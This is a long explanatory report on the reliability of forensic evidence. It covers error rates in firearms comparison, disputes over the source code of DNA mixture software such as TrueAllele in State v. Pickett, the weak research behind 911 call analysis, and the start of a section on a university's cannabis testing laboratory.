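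It is hard to know how many error-prone examiners work in the field, because those tested were volunteers. Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, reviewed black-box studies across forensic science and found that they relied on self-selected examiners and ignored missing answers. The review also found signs that these problems made the error rate look lower than it was in some studies. In the Ames study, 284 people enrolled and 66 never sent back results. No one knows how error-prone those 66 were, but if 15 of them had been as error-prone as the worst five examiners and the others had made no mistakes, the overall false positive rate would have been almost 3 percent. Requiring a random sample of working examiners to participate would largely remove this doubt.

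### The examiners' case

Defenders of firearms comparison have a stronger case than they did in 2016. *Firearm Forensics Has Proven Reliable in the Courtroom. And in the Lab*, a Scientific American opinion article by the Queens prosecutor Raymond Valerio and Nelson Bunn of the National District Attorneys Association, makes that case at length. Valerio and Bunn quote PCAST's co-chair, Eric Lander, who wrote that firearms analysis had fallen just short of scientific validity and that a second study would solve the problem. They argue that examiners now have that study and several more.

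The study the profession relies on most came from the Ames Laboratory and the FBI. Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1*, gave 173 examiners 8,640 comparisons and estimated false positive rates of 0.66 percent for bullets and 0.93 percent for cartridge cases. The researchers chose guns and ammunition likely to produce difficult samples, including steel cartridge cases, which take marks less readily than brass. However, several of the researchers worked for the FBI, whose own laboratory compares firearms. In a separate paper on the design, Monson, Smith and Bajic wrote that the study's purpose was "to validate current practice". That wording is odd because the test could have shown that the practice was unreliable.

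Max Guyll, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and colleagues including Burd and Wells ran a trial that avoids this objection, because none of the principal authors was a firearms examiner. They had 228 examiners make 1,811 comparisons of cartridge cases. Among some 1,429 conclusive answers, there were five false identifications and one false elimination. Their paper, *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, reports that more than 99 percent of conclusive answers were right, both when the guns were the same and when they differed. This is good evidence that the low count of outright errors does not come from researchers protecting their own field. But the pattern of inconclusives reappeared. When these were included, examiners reached the right answer in 93.4 percent of same-source comparisons and only 63.5 percent of different-source ones.

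Valerio and Bunn reply that inconclusive answers "do not send people to jail", and that PCAST itself left them out when it calculated error rates. This is a fair answer to anyone who quotes the 35 percent as the risk of a false match, but it doesn't address the possibility that examiners reach definite conclusions more readily in casework than in a study. In *The Field of Firearms Forensics is Flawed* (2022), Faigman, Nicholas Scurich and Thomas Albright call the way the studies arrive at error rates around 1 percent "dubious". They add that courts will accept weak claims unless outside experts explain what is wrong with the studies.

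The prosecutors also go further than the data when they write that an examiner who declares a match is right more than 99 percent of the time. A false positive rate below 1 percent does not imply that. In the first Ames study, where a third of the sets were true matches, 22 of the 1,097 identifications, or 2 percent, were wrong. If police compared a crime-scene cartridge case with many seized guns, so that only one comparison in twenty was a true match, the same examiners would be wrong in about one identification in six.

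More recent work suggests that no single error rate describes the field. Researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and Noblis, a research organisation, had 49 examiners make 3,156 bullet comparisons, some with damaged bullets. The Bullet Black Box Working Group, made up mostly of firearms examiners and including AFTE's president, then considered what the results meant for casework. Its *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025) warned that overall rates are likely to mislead, because the answers varied so much with the gun, the ammunition and the condition of the bullet. For example, bullets from a Glock 17 with an older type of rifling produced far more inconclusive or unsuitable answers than bullets from conventional barrels. The group thought the results were broadly consistent with the FBI and Ames study. But an expert who quotes "less than 1 percent"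 for a damaged Glock bullet is going against her own profession's advice, because that figure comes from different conditions.

### What the 37 percent counts

A much higher figure reached the public in October 2026, when the University of British Columbia publicised research by Sara Gordon, a law professor there. CityNews' *Evidence courts rely on in crime investigation may not be as accurate* (2026) reported that investigators had misidentified bullets 37 percent of the time in a test. Nautilus' *Is Criminal Forensics Bullshit?* traces the 37 percent to a proficiency-testing company's report on 280 respondents. Gordon had not run the test herself. *Some common forensics techniques aren't as reliable as courts presume* (Loriggio, 2026) reports that she had written three papers on how Canadian courts handle sniffer dogs, firearms evidence and bloodstains.

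Collaborative Testing Services, a commercial provider, released a firearms comparison test in October 2023. So many participants got it wrong that AFTE set up a committee to find out why. According to AFTE's *Report of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners* (2024), participants received three bullets from a CZ 75 pistol and four questioned bullets. Three of the questioned bullets came from a second CZ 75 with the same class characteristics, and the fourth came from a different make of pistol, so none came from the first CZ 75.

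On the three hard bullets, the 280 participants gave 840 answers: 161 false identifications, 272 eliminations and 407 inconclusives. Leaving out the inconclusives gives an error rate of 37 percent (161 ÷ 433), which is very probably the published figure. Counting them as acceptable gives 19 percent, and counting them as errors gives 68 percent. The first Ames study's error rate is 1.5 percent when inconclusives are left out.

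The 37 percent figure combines participants inside the United States, 9 percent of whom made at least one false identification, with participants outside it, about 51 percent of whom did. It is therefore not the error rate of North American crime laboratories. The provider could not tell whether everyone who sent in answers was a practising examiner, and participants complained of damaged and faintly marked bullets. One laboratory that tried the test beforehand called it the most difficult it had ever received, but also closer to casework than usual. Nine percent is still high, and AFTE's committee accepted that the American result was unusually bad compared with earlier tests.

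One participant described an error that a second examiner failed to catch, although Valerio and Bunn wrote that errors would be "vanishingly low" after such a check. The participant, an American examiner who had taken the company's tests since 1998 and had never before reported a wrong result, spent nearly ten hours on this one and matched a bullet to the wrong gun. A colleague who knew that conclusion reviewed the comparison and agreed with it. A single case can't show how often checking fails, but a reviewer who knows the first examiner's answer is a weaker safeguard than a blind reviewer.

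### Houston's blind tests

The participants in all these trials knew they were being tested. In 2015 Peter Stout, the head of the Houston Forensic Science Center, began using blind proficiency tests to avoid that problem. His staff prepared mock evidence with a known answer and mixed it in with routine casework. Examiners knew the tests existed but not which cases were tests. Anyone who spotted one earned a gift card, and anyone who wrongly reported a real case as a test owed the director a dollar.

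*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reported the early results. The examiners made no false identifications or false eliminations, but they answered "inconclusive" in about 40 percent of the comparisons that had a definite right answer. The absence of false matches is the best evidence so far that examiners are accurate when they do not know they are being tested. But only 11 examiners took part, all from one laboratory. If about 5 examiners in 218 are badly error-prone, as in the first Ames study, a group of 11 has roughly a three-in-four chance of including none of them.

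Scurich and the Houston team then looked at how examiners answered when they recognised a mock case as a test. According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), three of the 11 examiners recognised mock cases, one of them because the gun smelled too old for a recent shooting. Examiners answered "inconclusive" more often on the tests they recognised. Scurich's team published the finding in *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025). The Hawthorne effect is people changing their behaviour because they know they are being studied. If examiners avoid firm answers on tests they recognise, some of the 735 inconclusives in the Ames study might have been firm answers in casework, and some of those would have been wrong.

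Scurich calls this "direct proof", which is too strong. Whether examiners recognised a test was not randomised, so the mock cases they spotted may have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, an old gun that smells wrong might also leave poorer marks. Guyll told Undark that several problems prevent firm conclusions, and Todd Weller, a forensic scientist who sat on AFTE's committee, objected to comparing one laboratory's tests with national studies. The journal that published the paper has opened an investigation into concerns about it. Weaker evidence points the same way. Examiners in a 2022 survey said about 20 percent of their cases ended as inconclusive, whereas Scurich's team put the rate in earlier studies above 50 percent. Harder samples in the studies may explain part of that gap. Blind tests in more laboratories could settle the matter, and Houston has shown that they are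 practical.

### What judges did when somebody objected

Judges admitted firearms comparisons for most of the twentieth century with little argument, and a weak defence could have severe consequences. Alabama convicted Anthony Hinton of capital murder after a state examiner concluded that six bullets had come from a revolver found in his house. His lawyer did not hire a competent expert to rebut the examiner. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2014 because of the lawyer's failure, and Hinton went free after about thirty years on death row.

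More than half of the rulings collected in *Judging Firearms Evidence* date from 2009 or later, after the National Academies criticised the field. From 2019, psychologists and statisticians also began to testify about the studies, giving defendants the kind of outside experts that nobody could find in bullet lead cases. In *United States v. Tibbs*, a murder case in Washington, D.C., Judge Edelman heard testimony from such experts and ruled that the examiner could say, at most, that the gun "cannot be excluded" as the source.

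In a later double-murder case before the same judge, prosecutors took the unusual step of asking independent examiners to check the city laboratory's work. The laboratory had reported that one gun fired the cartridge cases at both scenes. The independent examiners concluded that there were two guns. The laboratory's own examiners looked again and agreed, but after a meeting with managers they reported "inconclusive." Under AFTE's rule, that answer would not have counted as an error. The laboratory lost its accreditation, and its firearms unit closed.

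In *Illinois v. Winfield*, lawyers from the Cook County Public Defender's Office asked for a hearing on whether matching a bullet to a gun had any scientific foundation. Judge William Hooks then barred the prosecution's examiner from testifying to a match. Balko's *Devil in the grooves* reports that he was the first judge in the country to exclude such testimony from a criminal trial. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Maryland's highest court imposed a narrower restriction in *Abruquah v. State* (2023), but its decision governs every trial in the state. The justices held that an examiner may testify only that the marks on a bullet or cartridge case are "consistent or inconsistent" with those from a known gun, and sent Kobina Abruquah's murder case back for a new trial.

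Most judges who have acted on the criticism have let the examiner testify but limited her wording in some such way. These limits may not help much, since a juror may well take "consistent with the defendant's gun" to mean that the gun fired the bullet. Many judges have not imposed even these limits. Khan and Carriquiry found that, across forensic disciplines, judges nearly always consider an error rate low enough to favour admission when lawyers challenge it. In Canada, judges have admitted firearms comparisons for almost a century, largely on examiners' own claims and without limiting what they may conclude, according to Gordon's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gordon on Gatekeeping Forensic Firearms Evidence in Canada* (2026).

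## DNA mixture software and the secrecy of its code

Firearms examiners judge for themselves whether two marks are similar enough, while DNA analysts with a sample from several people often leave the equivalent judgment to a computer program, which produces a number, sometimes in the trillions. This number is in some ways more objective than an examiner's opinion, but it depends on assumptions that analysts and programmers have made. The company behind TrueAllele, one of the leading programs, has spent more than a decade resisting defendants' requests to read its code.

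### From peaks to a number

Probabilistic genotyping software is meant for samples with too little DNA, or DNA from too many people, for an analyst to interpret unaided. The laboratory copies the DNA at a fixed set of places where people differ. At each place a person carries two variants, one from each parent, and an instrument records each variant as a peak. One person's DNA gives at most two peaks at a place. Three people can give six, but they often share variants, and shared variants add to the same peak. If there is very little DNA, a variant may fail to appear (drop-out) or a stray fragment may add a peak (drop-in). Copying also creates small false peaks called stutter.

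The analyst tells the program how many people she thinks contributed and which two hypotheses to compare, for example that the defendant and two strangers left the DNA, or that three strangers did. STRmix, which government laboratories in New Zealand and South Australia developed, then generates millions of possible profiles and works out which combinations best explain the peaks, as the Superior Court of New Jersey described in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025). The result is a likelihood ratio, the same measure that statisticians applied to bullet lead.

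An invented example shows how far one setting can move the answer. Suppose a faint sample comes from one person, and at one place the instrument shows a single peak, for variant 12. The suspect carries variants 12 and 14, so if the DNA is his, the 14 has dropped out. Let one in ten copies in the population be a 12, let *d* be the chance that any one copy drops out, and ignore drop-in. The likelihood ratio is

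*d*(1 − *d*) ÷ [0.01(1 − *d*²) + 0.18*d*(1 − *d*)]

where 0.01 is the share of people with two 12s and 0.18 is the share with one. If *d* is 0.1 percent, the ratio is about 0.1, so the peak is ten times more probable if the DNA came from somebody else. If *d* is 20 percent, the ratio is about 4, and the same peak counts against the suspect. The right value depends on how much DNA was in the sample, and the program combines results like this one from about twenty places.

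The result also depends on how many contributors the analyst assumes. She may count too few, because people who share variants can mask one another. Each extra person she assumes gives the program another possible source for peaks that don't fit the suspect.

*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) cites a review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that lists more than 20 factors affecting how well DNA mixture software performs. They include the number of people in the mixture, the amount of DNA, how much each person contributed, whether any of them are relatives, and how the laboratory adjusted the software to its own equipment.

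### When programs disagree

In a 2016 New York case, two leading programs gave different results for the same DNA sample. Prosecutors had charged Nicholas Hillary with murdering a boy. STRmix linked Hillary to DNA from under the boy's fingernails, and TrueAllele did not. The court acquitted him. Nobody knows for certain whose DNA was in the sample, so the case can't show which program was right.

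Cybergenetics, the company that sells TrueAllele, publicises a similar disagreement in *New York v. D.R.*, a case involving a gun from a murder investigation. The city laboratory's software gave an uninformative result, while TrueAllele excluded the defendant with a ratio of 1 to 126 trillion. The company cites this as proof that its program gets more out of the data. That may be true, but a defendant whose laboratory used the weaker program would still have got a different result.

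Programs can all link a defendant to an item and still differ widely on the strength of the evidence. Mark Perlin, the chief executive of Cybergenetics and TrueAllele's developer, ran five publicly available programs on DNA from a gun in a federal case. He reported in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* that all five connected the gun to the defendant, Anderson, and that the two most powerful gave figures in the trillions, as TrueAllele had. The five figures ranged from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion, which is ten billion times as large. A juror who began with odds of one to a million that Anderson had left DNA on the gun would still think it unlikely after hearing the lowest figure, at about 1 to 585. After hearing the highest, she would put the odds at 17 million to 1 in favour. Some of this spread is expected, because simpler programs ignore the height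 of the peaks and so use less of the data, but a jury normally hears only one of the figures.

### Who validated the software

Testing programs on samples with a known answer could settle which ones to trust, and laboratories have run many such tests. The NIST review describes more than 60 validation studies of various programs, including eight of TrueAllele. Abebe and colleagues point out that Perlin co-authored seven of the eight, and that the other includes thanks to him and two of his employees for their guidance and comments.

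Hardly anyone besides Perlin had published a test of his software, though developers do have to test their own programs and he presumably knows better than anyone how to run his. The programs may well be accurate for many kinds of sample, but NIST concluded in its 2021 draft review that there was too little public data for outsiders to assess how reliable DNA mixture interpretation is, including interpretation by software. It urged laboratories to publish their validation data.

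New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool and used it in more than 1,300 cases between 2011 and 2017. A federal judge gave the defence access to the program's source code, and Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who examined it, found coding errors. According to a court brief by Upturn, a group that campaigns on technology and justice, he also found that the program did not carry out the method described in its validation studies. If so, the published studies had validated a different calculation from the one used in casework.

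The Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), cited the program as a warning, saying it was unreliable and the city had to abandon it. John Buckleton, the creator of STRmix, was less critical. In a paper that prosecutors later relied on, he and his colleagues called the disputed routine "minor and largely innocuous" and said that testing had revealed it and the code had only confirmed the cause. Buckleton sells a rival program and has his own reasons to prefer tests to code inspections. But even on his account, somebody needed access to both the program and the code to establish what had happened. New York's highest court criticised the medical examiner's methods for a different reason in 2020, objecting to the reliance on validation by an insular agency, according to *State of New Jersey v. Daniel Rochat* on the legal summary site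 Midpage.

### State v. Pickett

In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The officers chased and arrested Corey Pickett and another man, and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Traditional DNA analysis identified Pickett as the main contributor to two samples from the mask, but the samples from the guns were too poor for that method. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software identified Pickett as a source of the DNA on the revolver.

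Perlin testified for two days at a hearing on whether to admit the result. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for TrueAllele's source code. Perlin answered that the code was a trade secret and that nobody needed it to judge the program. He said the code had about 170,000 lines and that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it all.

Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert inspect the code in a room the company chose, with a company representative present and a video camera running. The expert could take only handwritten notes and would face an automatic fine of $1 million for any breach of confidentiality. Adams, whom Pickett's lawyers had hired, said he could not review the code rigorously without running it and doubted that any expert would accept the liability. The company later dropped some of the conditions, including one that he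 hand over his notes, but the two sides never agreed.

The trial judge sided with the company, but the Appellate Division reversed his ruling in February 2021. The appellate court held that a defendant who shows a "particularized need" may have the source code, along with records of testing, bugs and changes, under an order that protects the company's secrets. In deciding, a trial judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case.

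By then, the prosecutor had conceded that no independent expert had ever examined the code. Upturn also noted that the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's samples was newer than every validation study the state had cited. A later version can contain new faults, so those studies could not fully establish the reliability of the version used in his case.

The state asked the appeals judges to reconsider. On 1 March 2021 the trial court issued a protective order, and on 9 April the Supreme Court of New Jersey, in *State v. Pickett* (2021), declined to hear the state's appeal. The company's own list of rulings, Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Source Code*, has no entries for Pickett after March 2021. Its list of admissibility outcomes, *TrueAllele Cases* (2024), doesn't include him. Neither list shows whether a defence expert ever read the code or a judge ruled on the DNA evidence.

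A federal judge in Pennsylvania found the ruling persuasive and ordered disclosure in *United States v. Ellis*, which Matthews (2022), in *Litigating DNA Software Panel*, calls the first federal case to order disclosure of TrueAllele's code. In June 2026 the Supreme Court of New Jersey took up the ruling's test again in *State of New Jersey v. Tybear Miles* (2026), a case about facial recognition. The justices could not tell from the record whether Miles needed the source code, and observed that he did not yet know either. The Jersey Vindicator reported that they said defendants should generally receive basic information about a facial recognition search but must show a particular need before they can see trade secrets. That need can be hard to show, because the best evidence of it may be in the code itself.

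Winning access does not always lead to a review either. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who work in or with public defenders' offices in the United States. Several complained that when a judge allowed them to scrutinise a program thoroughly, the prosecutors or the company withdrew the evidence. The withdrawal probably helps the defendant, but the program goes into the next case unexamined.

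### What each check can miss

Perlin responds to demands for his source code by saying that you learn how a car works by driving it rather than by studying its blueprints. "Lawyers read, scientists test," he told Forensic Magazine for *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. He is right that code alone doesn't reveal an error rate. Even if an expert confirms that the program carries out the method its makers describe, the method may still perform badly on faint DNA mixtures from four people.

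People who inspect code can also miss faults. The Appellate Division had claimed that analysts found errors in STRmix after a court forced its owners to reveal the code. STRmix's developers (2021) disputed this, saying that outside experts had inspected the code three times and found no fault that affected its performance, although it did contain some faults at the time. The developers are defending their own product, but if their account is accurate, it is good evidence that a code inspection can fail.

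Independent inspection sometimes doesn't happen even when the software isn't claimed as a trade secret. In the *Caneiro* case, a New Jersey judge heard twelve days of testimony and argument about STRmix, whose owners have never claimed trade secrecy over it, according to Forensic Magazine. Computer scientists for the defence testified that a comprehensive review of the software was essential, but none of them had completed one for the hearing, as the judge noted when he found STRmix reliable. Secrecy might explain such a gap with TrueAllele but can't here, so the labour involved is a likelier reason. The state's experts were STRmix's developers, its early supporters and scientists who use it daily.

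Published validation studies measure errors only for the samples and software version that the researchers tested. If a program is always right on 99 percent of mixtures and always wrong on the rest, a study may report 99 percent accuracy, but that figure does not help a defendant whose sample is in the remaining 1 percent. An independent team would face the same difficulty, because it also has to choose its samples before anyone knows what the next case will look like.

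The defence can instead run the program on samples similar to the one in the case. This is the most direct way to find out how the program performs under those conditions, but it will miss faults that appear only under other conditions. The defence needs a working copy of the program and enough similar samples from known contributors.

### Letting the defence choose the test

Abebe and colleagues worked out a formal version of this last check, which they call robust adversarial testing. The defence chooses a family *F* of groups of test samples, each sharing some feature with the sample in the case. It also chooses a check, meaning a measure of performance and a pass mark. The program *A* passes only if

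check(*A*, *Q*) = Pass for every group *Q* in *F*

so a good average cannot make up for one bad group.

Suppose a gun carries about 100 picograms of DNA from three people, roughly the amount in fifteen human cells. A database holds 1,000 comparisons between a mixture and a person who did not contribute to it. The defence is worried about false inclusions, in which the program reports strong support for such a person having contributed, and sets a limit of 5 percent on their rate.

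| Test mixtures | Comparisons | False inclusions | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole database | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | Pass |
| Three people | 200 | 6 | 3% | Pass |
| 75 to 125 picograms | 150 | 6 | 4% | Pass |
| Three people and 75 to 125 picograms | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | Fail |

The prosecution's expert could truthfully quote the 1 percent figure, and the program would also pass if the defence looked at each feature separately. The problem appears only when the two features are considered together, and the program fails the test as a whole because the defendant's sample has both.

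A weakness of the method is that a defence team can keep dividing the data until something fails. If the true error rate were exactly 5 percent in every group, about one in twenty groups of 40 would do this badly by luck, so a team that tried twenty separate groups could expect to find one. Small groups are also a problem, because even a perfect score can't rule out a high error rate. If only eight comparisons also matched the proportions of DNA from the three people, and the program got all eight right, the usual calculation would still allow a true error rate as high as 31 percent. Abebe and colleagues would count that as a failure, reasoning that a program hasn't been shown to work under the relevant conditions if nobody has tested it under them.

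That seems reasonable for a feature as basic as the number of contributors. Applying it to every feature at once would rule out all such software, a tension Abebe and colleagues acknowledge. They rely on the rules of evidence to keep out irrelevant groups, and on researchers to advise on where to set the pass mark. The case for giving the defence the final say on the pass mark seems weaker, since its client gains if the software fails. A judge could let the defence pick the samples but set the pass mark herself before anyone runs the program.

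A more practical obstacle is that few defence lawyers could carry out such a test. The people Jin and Salehi interviewed relied heavily on outside experts, but had trouble finding qualified ones who were willing to help, and finding the money to pay them. A national survey that Jin and Salehi cite found that almost three quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum number of cases per lawyer.

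### The vendors' record in court

Cybergenetics says it already gives lawyers what they need. According to its press release, *TrueAllele featured on 'Dateline' episode in bucket hat case*, legal teams can run the program on their own data, subject to the company's access policies, and see the code in confidence. The terms the company offered in Pickett's case show how restrictive such access can be.

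The company defends secrecy on commercial grounds. Perlin told the New Jersey courts that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that the code would be valuable to them. But one of those competitors, STRmix, has managed without trade secret claims. Its creator says it has been used in more than 220,000 cases worldwide, so disclosure does not appear to have ruined the business. A protective order barring the defence's expert from working for a competitor, as Pickett's lawyers proposed, would also deal with most of the risk.

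Perlin also pointed to more than thirty validation studies and publications. He did not tell the court that he, or current or former employees of his company, had taken part in them.

The vendors' other reply is that judges keep admitting their results. According to *TrueAllele Cases*, judges had admitted TrueAllele evidence in 43 of 47 listed cases by May 2024, and nobody used it in the other four. The company also says it has assisted the defence in 315 cases, and it links its work to the exoneration or release of twelve people who were in prison or facing charges. If even some of those claims hold up, the software has done good, and barring it from court altogether would hurt some innocent people.

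The record of courts admitting the software's results is weaker evidence of accuracy. Cases in which prosecutors withdraw the result don't count as defeats, and by the company's account many defendants plead guilty before anyone testifies. Cybergenetics' list of source code rulings covers 24 cases, of which only Pickett's and one in Virginia show a disclosure order that no higher court has overturned. The list omits *Ellis*, which the company lost. Its most recent entry is a Georgia judge's refusal to order disclosure in February 2026. Judges also rely on one another's decisions, so one lenient ruling can support many later ones. The FBI defended its bullet-lead tests with the same kind of argument, which was no stronger in that case.

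The prosecution of Patrick Napoleon in Oklahoma followed this pattern. A Tulsa police laboratory could neither include nor exclude him as a source of the DNA on a sock and a pair of trousers found after a stabbing in 2017. His first trial ended without a verdict. The state then paid a private company, Sorenson Forensics, to analyse the results with a program called BulletProof, which found it far more likely that he was a major contributor. At the admissibility hearing, Sorenson's chief executive argued that courts in other states, the FBI and the federal firearms bureau used such programs. A jury convicted Napoleon, and he received 65 years. On appeal, his lawyers argued that no judge could know whether BulletProof was reliable without its source code. The state's highest criminal court unanimously rejected the argument in December 2025, as NonDoc reported in *Court of Criminal Appeals allows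 use of 'BulletProof,' probabilistic genotyping software program* (2026). Prosecutors elsewhere in Oklahoma can now cite that decision.

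## Methods that decide cases before trial: 911 call analysis and a university's cannabis tests

Patrick Napoleon lost his appeal, but his lawyers at least knew that a computer program had produced the evidence against him. Defendants often never learn that someone has used 911 call analysis on them. Its practitioners listen to an emergency call and judge whether the caller committed the reported crime. A detective can use the analysis to pick a suspect, and a prosecutor can use it to plan a trial, without either mentioning it in court.

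Tracy Harpster devised 911 call analysis as a police officer in Moraine, Ohio, a city that averages less than one murder a year. For a master's thesis in 2006, he collected 100 recordings of 911 calls about homicides. According to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that investigated the method, half of the callers had turned out to be guilty of something. Harpster listed 20 signs of guilt and counted how often they occurred in the guilty callers' recordings. The signs include answering "Huh?" to a dispatcher and saying an isolated "please". In a later report, he and Susan Adams, the FBI instructor who had inspired him, counted a Colorado widow's use of the word "blood" against her, though they considered "bleeding" harmless.

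A hundred calls, almost two-thirds of them from Ohio, is a small sample, but a worse problem is that Harpster used the same recordings to find the signs and to test them. If a researcher tries 100 features of speech that have nothing to do with guilt, about five will seem related to it by chance, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Those five will still seem related to guilt if she checks them against the same calls, so she would need new calls to discover the error.

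*Analyzing 911 Homicide Calls for Indicators of Guilt or Innocence* (Harpster, Adams and Jarvis, 2009) described the work as exploratory. But *Nine-One-One Homicide Calls and Statement Analysis* (Adams and Harpster, 2008) had already presented it to police without calling it exploratory, in an FBI bulletin with about 200,000 readers. Jarvis told ProPublica that he had advised Harpster and Adams to do more research and was uncomfortable with the method's use in real cases.

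Harpster later taught the method to detectives, dispatchers and prosecutors, charging up to $3,500 for an eight-hour class, and spoke at more than 130 conferences between 2006 and 2017. The Ohio Supreme Court approved the course several times for lawyers' continuing education. It relied on the course's sponsor to evaluate it, and in 2018 the sponsor was a local prosecutor. ProPublica documented more than 100 cases in 26 states in which the method played a pivotal role in an arrest, a prosecution or a conviction. The true number is probably higher, since nobody keeps a list. Many of the documented cases came from endorsements that former students had sent to Harpster, so the count doesn't measure how often the method was wrong.

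### What later studies found

*This Police Method Is Used to Infer Guilt From 911 Calls* (Sanford, 2026) reports that by June 2026 other researchers had published at least eight studies that tested the method or tried to replicate it, and that these studies repeatedly failed to confirm the signs. One of the earlier studies, *911 Calls in homicide cases*, came from James Madison University and used 50 calls. Of nine signs based on Harpster's, two were significantly linked to guilt, but one occurred in only five calls and the other in four.

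*911 What's Your Emergency?* (Miller, Merola and colleagues, 2021) compared 175 calls: 100 about real suicides, 18 in which a killer passed off a homicide as a suicide, 26 from other killers and 31 from people who had no part in the homicide they reported. The signs of deception it found overlapped little with those in earlier studies. Harpster had treated variation in a caller's pitch and tone as a sign of innocence, but it was more common among the deceptive callers in this sample.

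The fullest test came from the FBI's own Behavioral Analysis Unit. O'Donnell, Shelton and colleagues (2022), in *My child is missing*, collected 70 calls from people reporting a missing child. In 27 of them, the caller had killed the child or knew that the child was dead. Two coders scored each call without knowing which kind it was. They used the COPS Scale, a checklist by Harpster and Adams with 38 signs of guilt and only 15 of innocence. Of 43 items tested, six were significantly more common among the lying callers. Dividing the study's counts by the number of callers in each group gives a rough likelihood ratio for each:

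| Sign | Lying callers | Truthful callers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats claims to convince the dispatcher | 63% | 23% | 2.7 |
| Evades questions | 70% | 28% | 2.5 |
| Delays at the start of the call | 70% | 30% | 2.3 |
| Gives information in the wrong order | 44% | 21% | 2.1 |
| Uses awkward phrases | 85% | 42% | 2.0 |
| Uses vague words such as "maybe" | 96% | 74% | 1.3 |

Chance alone would produce one or two such results, so some of these signs may be informative, but they are weak evidence. For comparison, an identification in the first Ames firearms study had a likelihood ratio of about 98. If one in 20 people who report a missing child is lying, a caller's repeated attempts to convince the dispatcher would raise the chance that the caller is lying to about one in eight, and a detective who took the sign as proof would usually be wrong. Irrelevant detail, the strongest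 sign of guilt in Harpster's calls, turned up in 63 of the 70 calls and didn't separate the two groups.

Adams replied to ProPublica that no single sign is enough and that investigators should consider the signs in combination, along with the facts of the case. This is reasonable, because weak signs can add up. If the six in the table were independent, a caller who showed all of them would have a combined likelihood ratio of nearly 90. They are probably not independent, since a caller who is stalling will probably also be vague and evasive. Anyone who built a new checklist from those six would also have to test it on new calls, which Harpster and his co-authors did not do with the original. In the one case where ProPublica reported a full tally, a Colorado state agent found 39 signs of guilt and none of innocence in Kathy Carpenter's call about her murdered friend. She spent three months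 in jail before someone else confessed.

Harpster says his critics don't understand the method or how to use it, and that he helps defence lawyers as well as prosecutors. "The research is designed to find the truth wherever it goes," he told ProPublica. In an email to a prosecutor, he argued that nobody can understand the work without analysing all the data. But when researchers with a federal grant to study 1,000 calls asked for his data, he told them he never shares it.

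One of those researchers, the psychologist Jessica Salerno, has found a likely reason why the method appeals to police. In experiments that Sanford describes, Salerno and her colleagues played people the same 911 script, read with more or less emotion. Both police officers and civilians grew more suspicious when the caller showed little emotion, and officers stayed suspicious even when the caller showed a moderate amount. In real calls with known outcomes, listeners linked a flat voice with guilt whether the courts had later convicted the caller or exonerated him. A class that teaches officers to distrust such callers will therefore seem to confirm what they already suspected.

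### Keeping the method out of court

In 2009 an Alabama judge barred Harpster from testifying because no other studies supported his work. When prosecutors in Iowa wanted him as an expert soon afterwards, he proposed teaching others instead. One of the prosecutors, Jill Esteves, explained in an email that he did not want "a legal precedent prohibiting the admission of his research".

Emails that ProPublica obtained show that instead of calling Harpster, prosecutors put a dispatcher or detective who had taken the class on the stand as an ordinary witness, and asked her to say from training and experience why the call didn't sound like an innocent person's. In many places, the prosecution doesn't have to disclose the analysis, or any consultation with Harpster, unless it presents the witness as an expert. Without that disclosure, the defence lawyer has nothing to challenge before trial and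 no reason to hire a psychologist or a statistician.

A jury may see evidence that depends on the method without hearing about the method itself. Sharman's *Zombie Forensics* recounts the case of Jessica Logan, an Illinois mother serving 33 years over the death of her baby in 2019. Detective Eric Matthews had taken Harpster's course five months earlier, and within a minute of playing Logan's call he noted that he was sure she had killed the child. He then filmed her re-enacting the night with a doll, and the pathologist saw the film before finalising his finding of smothering. Three other pathologists later disagreed with that finding. Matthews had not given the prosecutors his analysis of the call in writing, let alone the defence. Jurors learned of it only because Logan's lawyer mishandled the cross-examination, which let Matthews tell them he had heard "mostly all guilty indicators".

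Judges have sometimes blocked such testimony when a lawyer objected. A Nevada judge refused to let a detective testify about the method because he saw no "reliable methodology or science". In Michigan, Judge John McBain let a detective testify as an expert against Riley Spitler, a 16-year-old who had shot his brother and said it was an accident. McBain reasoned that a state commission recognised Harpster's course. A commission official told ProPublica that it only funds courses and hardly reviews their content. Appeals judges threw out Spitler's murder conviction.

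### What the Chicago laboratory could measure

The Analytical Forensic Testing Laboratory at the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC) opened in 2004 to test racehorses. From 2016 to 2024, it also tested human blood and urine for THC, the component of cannabis that makes people high. Jennifer Bash, a former State Police toxicologist, led the human testing under the laboratory's director, A. Karl Larsen.

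In 2016 Illinois made it an offence to drive with 5 nanograms or more of THC per millilitre of blood, or 10 in any "other bodily substance", a term the law did not define. A driver over the limit is guilty even without any sign of impairment. Injustice Watch, a nonprofit newsroom in Chicago, found that Illinois had followed other states in choosing 5 nanograms and that the figure had no scientific support. Scientists do not agree on how much THC impairs a driver, so even a perfectly accurate blood test can't show that a driver was too high to drive.

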